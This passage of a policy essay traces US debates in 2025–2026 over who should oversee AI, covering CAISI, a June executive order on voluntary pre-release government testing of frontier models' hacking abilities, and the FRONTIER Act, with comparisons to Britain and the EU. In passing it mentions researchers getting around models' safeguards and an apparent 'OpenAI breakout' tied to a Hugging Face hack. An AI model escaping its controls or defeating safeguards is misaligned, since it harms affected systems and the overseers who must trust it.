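An agency with ample powers may still not know how to test an AI system. In April 2025, Jay Obernolte, who had chaired the House AI Task Force, said in a speech that sectoral regulators could not all be experts on AI (Nextgov, *Obernolte calls on fellow lawmakers to tackle sector-specific AI regulation*, 2025). He wanted to give them testing methods, regulatory sandboxes and a shared pool of technical staff, so that no agency would have to start from nothing.

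By early 2026 Obernolte had chosen CAISI to provide much of this. The centre had begun under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and already developed tests and standards. At a House hearing on 14 January, he called it a "critical hub for technical AI expertise", according to the transcript from Hendrix. In his *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte*, he promised a bill that would give CAISI a formal basis in law.

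Obernolte explained the plan at an industry conference on 5 February. *US Representative Obernolte calls for 'hub and spoke' AI legislation* (Whitford, 2026) reports that he contrasted it with the EU's "centralized" approach. CAISI, the hub, would create what he called a "regulatory toolbox", and the spokes, agencies such as the FDA, would use it to make and enforce rules in their own fields. Obernolte wanted the same law to preempt state rules that intruded on interstate commerce. He said that federal rules and preemption had to come together, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a 'long-term solution,' lawmaker says* (2026).

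His main example, as MeriTalk reported it, was that a model might be unacceptably risky in a pacemaker but completely benign in a video game. By this reasoning, the FDA should examine the pacemaker closely, and nobody needs to hold the game to the same standard. As in 2024, he pointed to the FDA's permits for AI in medical devices, which he said now numbered in the "thousands".

The example is a good argument for judging products by their use, but it does not distinguish his plan from the EU's. European medical-device authorities would also handle the pacemaker, and the AI Act leaves most video games alone. As with the software that reads chest scans, the plans differ over the underlying general-purpose model, which the AI Office oversees in Europe.

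The video game example also shows a possible gap in agency coverage. Suppose a character in the game, running on the same model, encourages a child to self-harm. CAISI could design a test for that behaviour, but no federal agency specifically regulates video games. The FTC might act if the company had behaved unfairly or deceptively. Otherwise, it is not obvious which agency would use the test.

Obernolte's plan resembles the British one, though it covers less of the coordination that Nabil wanted to copy:

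| Task | UK | Nabil's proposal | Obernolte's plan, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making and enforcing rules | Existing regulators | Existing regulators | Existing regulators |
| Common principles | Five, without legal force | A set that Congress puts into law | None announced |
| Technical help | AISI tests frontier models; a central team supports regulators | A central body advises regulators | CAISI supplies tests, standards and expertise |
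| Finding gaps and conflicts between regulators | A central government team | The same central body | No body announced |

The resemblance does not show that Obernolte took the idea from Britain. Neither MeriTalk nor Route Fifty reports him mentioning the UK, and he had supported regulation by sector since at least 2024. He traced CAISI's work to the Biden administration. There is an earlier British connection, since the two governments set up their AI safety institutes around the time of a summit in Britain in November 2023 and agreed the next spring to develop tests together. But that cooperation was on testing models and had little to do with who should regulate medical devices or banks.

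The National Taxpayers Union Foundation wrote to Obernolte's subcommittee about institutional design the day after the January hearing, in *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026). Obernolte had already chosen CAISI as his hub by then, so the letter is poor evidence that Nabil's British argument influenced him.

It was unclear whether the hub could do the job. At the January hearing, Obernolte asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, whether CAISI had enough resources. Kratsios answered that it could "certainly benefit from more" (FedScoop, 2026). House Democrats also questioned him about the loss of federal staff (Government Executive, *Democrats question White House tech lead on how workforce churn will impact*, 2026) and cuts to science agencies (Scientific American). Shared tools would save each agency some work, but the agencies would still need people who knew how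 to use them and had time to follow up on the results.

### The White House rules out a new regulator

On 20 March 2026 the administration sided with existing agencies. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) told Congress that it "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and should instead rely on existing regulators with subject expertise and on industry-led standards. It also asked for regulatory sandboxes and for preemption of state laws that placed undue burdens on AI.

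These were recommendations, not law. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* notes that the framework followed a December 2025 executive order and, unlike earlier White House strategies, asked Congress for specific legislation.

The White House cited neither the EU nor the UK. Its position fits the British preference for existing regulators, but it proposed no common principles for them and no central team to find gaps. It did not mention CAISI, but its wording left room for it, because a body that writes tests and voluntary standards is not a rulemaking body. The White House therefore endorsed the existing agencies that Obernolte called spokes without including his central hub.

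The omission mattered most for frontier models. The White House wanted to stop states from regulating AI development, which it considered an interstate matter with consequences for national security. It asked Congress to ensure that national security agencies had enough technical skill to understand frontier models and plan for any dangers, in part by consulting the developers. It did not propose letting any agency demand access to a model or delay its release. Less than three months later, Trump signed an order that turned toward closer oversight of these models, as Zweifel-Keegan observed in *A view from DC*.

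## May to December 2026: oversight of the most capable models reopens the question

In May 2026, about six weeks after the White House told Congress not to create a new AI regulator, its officials were discussing whether the government should examine new models before release. Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, prompted the discussions. Anthropic had given a preview to about 50 companies. When it planned to raise the number to 120, the White House objected, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

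### A danger that belongs to no sector

In February Obernolte had argued that a model could be too risky for a pacemaker and harmless in a video game. That reasoning works well for risks that come from the product, but badly for hacking. Suppose a model finds a flaw in an operating system that hospitals, banks and water companies use. The FDA can press device makers to patch the flaw, and bank regulators can press banks to do the same. Neither supervises the model, so neither can decide whether its developer should release it.

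PYMNTS's *In an About-Face, Trump Administration Considers Vetting New AI Models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned financial executives about such models. The EU was in contact with Anthropic about testing European banks for weaknesses, according to Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026). Both steps were sensible, but they protected only the financial industry, and the models can be used against any industry.

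A danger that crosses sectors does not necessarily require a new agency, because some existing agencies also work across sectors. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) deals with threats to all kinds of infrastructure, and the National Security Agency (NSA) has a cybersecurity directorate. It was harder to say what either agency could do if a developer did not want to cooperate.

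Officials disagreed about government review of new models. Some wanted the government to see the models first but have no power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The White House cyber office was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* describes a split between economic and technology advisers, who worried about complicating the use of AI, and national security officials, who worried about a major cyberattack.

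### What the comparison with Britain meant

On 4 May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order to set up a working group of technology executives and officials. The group might recommend a formal review of new models. The Times, as quoted by Platformer, wrote that the review "could be similar to one being developed in Britain", attributing the comparison to people in the industry and the administration. It said Britain had assigned several government bodies to ensure that models meet certain safety standards.

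Some of the people involved, then, had Britain in mind. Which part of Britain's system they meant is much less clear, because the passage names no British body. AISI is the obvious candidate, but it is a single institute and cannot ensure that a model meets any standard. "Several government bodies" sounds more like the sectoral regulators in the white paper, but none of them supervises models as such.

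Britain therefore had no working system that matched the description. The phrase "being developed" could refer to plans that ministers had not yet made public. Most likely, the sources were thinking of AISI's tests and described them loosely.

PYMNTS kept the Times's cautious wording, but other outlets presented the possible resemblance as borrowing, without new evidence. Quartz described one option as "modeled loosely on the U.K.'s approach", and by the morning of 5 May, Semafor was calling the White House plan "modeled after Britain's approach".

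Also on 5 May, Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give the US government early access to their models for CAISI to review. Microsoft said it had signed a similar agreement with AISI, according to Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. The US and British arrangements are closely alike, but this can be explained without recent British influence. CAISI had begun as AISI's American counterpart, and the administration had promised in July 2025 to work with companies on testing models for national security risks.

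### The June executive order

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that the White House had invited AI executives to a signing in late May but abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR identified two notable changes from the May draft. The order cut the maximum time the government may have with a model from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. It also added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

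The text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop classified tests of how well models can hack. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

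All of this is voluntary. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or government clearance before release.

The order's voluntary access without a veto roughly matches what AISI has. But the order mentions neither Britain nor the EU, and the two arrangements are otherwise different. AISI is a research body, while Trump gave the American tests to the Treasury and two security agencies. Because the order involves several government bodies, it fits the Times's description of the British model more closely than Britain's own arrangements did.

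It also kept to the administration's preference for existing agencies, though the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, noted that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget. By early August the White House had finished the voluntary framework, but it had not disclosed what the tests measured or what companies had to report, according to Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026).

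### Two models go dark

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) gives the background. Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and the company's chief executive told Bessent about it. The order followed within about a day. According to Anthropic, the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It was also unclear whether export law applied, since a foreigner who uses a model on an American server never receives the software.

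Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with new legal authority for emergencies and adequate funding. He also wants a path toward mutual recognition, in which the US and its allies would accept one another's reviews. He argues that even if the technical evidence about Anthropic's models was sound, government officials had no trusted way to check it and no proportionate remedy.

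He also addresses the objection, which Hawley raised in 2023, that industry or politicians would capture such an agency. He replies that in June an untested claim from one company led to the shutdown of another company's products. He thinks this is already capture, and that a formal institution could at least have safeguards against it.

This argument strongly supports a fixed procedure, but it gives less reason to think a new agency would stay out of politics. The Pentagon had been in a public dispute with Anthropic since March, and a president who wanted to punish a company could pressure an agency too. Much would depend on the safeguards against such pressure. An American copy of the EU AI Office would not supply them, because the Office is part of the EU's executive.

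The pressure on companies continued after the shutdown. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios called it the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. The request was not part of a licensing system, but for a few weeks it had a similar effect.

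### Who would hold the power

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, had meanwhile released a 269-page draft bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported that the bill would write CAISI into law under a director appointed by the commerce secretary. The proposal went beyond the hub Obernolte had described in February. Large developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

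Trahan said the draft would position the United States "to set the global standard on AI". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes neither her nor Obernolte citing Europe or Britain as a model. The critics in the article, from Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, were mainly concerned that the bill would stop states from making their own rules.

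In July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a US organization that brokerage firms fund and that regulates them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities. The review would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of offering a model in the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, developed with Bessent's involvement.

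Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy examined the idea in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They thought the form could be reasonable but saw problems with the details. If developers paid for their own reviews, the reviewers might go easy on them, as credit-rating agencies did with the issuers who paid them before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA requires public members to outnumber industry representatives on its board, but they noted that public members can also develop conflicts of interest. They proposed that only money from outside the industry should fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested".

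In their argument, the new body would have to win over Brussels and London. They expect allied governments there, and in Seoul and Tokyo, to be reluctant to let an American body with industry funding set international standards. This seems right, particularly for Brussels, which already has a public office with legal powers over the same models and would have little reason to accept an American certificate in place of its own evaluation. London might be more willing, since AISI already works with the companies, but Britain would be giving an industry-funded body a say in what it considers safe.

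On 23 July, the day that article appeared, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It divides the work among several parties:

- A new under secretary of commerce for AI security writes the rules for developers' safety plans, receives reports of serious incidents, and licenses private organisations to check the largest developers.
- Those private organisations assess the developers, with access to their unredacted records.
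- The commerce secretary can suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the secretary makes a fresh finding.
- Developers can challenge an order in a hearing and then in federal court.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names neither the EU nor the UK. The bill would have developers draw on unspecified "widely accepted" international practices, which could include European ones. When announcing the bill, Trahan cited an American event from that week, apparently the OpenAI breakout that led to the Hugging Face hack.

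The FRONTIER Act is the American design that most resembles the European division of labour. One central official, an under secretary, would make rules for the most capable models, while existing agencies would go on regulating medical devices and banks. Obernolte had spent two years warning against a new European-style bureaucracy. He could fairly answer that this one would deal only with catastrophic risks, and that private organisations would do much of the checking. But the under secretary would be a new federal rulemaker for AI, which is hard to reconcile with the White House's advice in March.

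The bill would also have changed the events of June. Under the bill, the federal government could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. The commerce secretary would have had to give reasons and, if there was time, let Anthropic fix the problem first. An export order on other grounds might still be possible.

| Design | Who would examine developers or models | Must developers take part? | Who could keep a model off the market |
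|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Federal agencies | No | Nobody gains a new power |
| Hassabis's FINRA-style body | An industry-funded body | Not at first; later, to offer a model in the US | The review would become a condition of release |
| FRONTIER Act | Private organisations with a federal licence | Yes, if they are among the largest | The commerce secretary, in an emergency |

The FRONTIER Act applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes that a model belongs in its strictest group. The bill tells the under secretary to consider improvements in efficiency, which let developers build equally capable models with less computing power, but it would allow the under secretary only to raise the threshold, not lower it. A dangerous model could therefore fall outside the Act because its training used too little computing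 power.

Funding is another problem. The June draft had authorised $100 million a year for three years and special pay for technical experts, but the July bill authorised neither and no longer mentioned CAISI. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line among the definitions creates the under secretary's post. The under secretary would still have 180 days to write most of the rules. A revision Trahan proposed in November included an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, which may answer part of this complaint.

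In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by mid-September. Later that month, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board, also inside the Commerce Department. The magazine Reason reported in November that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to go much further by banning superintelligence and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Neither foreign model includes a comparable department, and the British government rejected British lawmakers' request for a similar ban.

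### Europe's enforcement comes late to the debate

The Hassabis, Rasser and Council on Foreign Relations proposals and the FRONTIER Act were all published before the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. At that point the powers were set out in law, but the Office had not yet used them.

People who joined the debate in the autumn had only slightly more evidence to draw on. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that the Commission sent its first information requests to more than 30 AI companies, covering safety, security and copyright. Mills discusses these requests alongside the Schatz–Warner bill and its penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, but the timing does not show that the senators took the idea for their board from the EU.

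An American supporter of a dedicated regulator could cite the letters as proof that the Office was willing to act. A critic could answer that sending 30 letters is easy, and that the Office's small evaluation unit might struggle to test the models they concerned. Both would be right, but it would still be unclear whether the Office could find a dangerous flaw that a company had missed or hidden.

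### Britain's access depends on Washington

In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies review new models before AISI tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gave the reason as "because they're American companies". A Reuters report, carried in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), gave the more practical reason that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners.

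The companies did not object, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which cites Politico. Anthropic then limited AISI's access to Mythos 5.1. By 11 October the administration had changed its mind and was again letting companies share models with AISI before release, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

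AISI lost early access to an important model because of a request from another government, which then withdrew it. AISI's technical skill had not changed in those few weeks. Britain could try to persuade Washington, but it had no law it could use to require access.

The American framework is also voluntary, but Washington has more leverage. After the Commerce Department forced two models offline in June, companies may not treat the next request as optional. The EU AI Office has a different kind of leverage because it can legally demand access to a model on the European market, even if the White House objects. A developer could respond by keeping the model out of Europe, but it would lose European customers, whereas it can refuse AISI access without losing sales in Britain.
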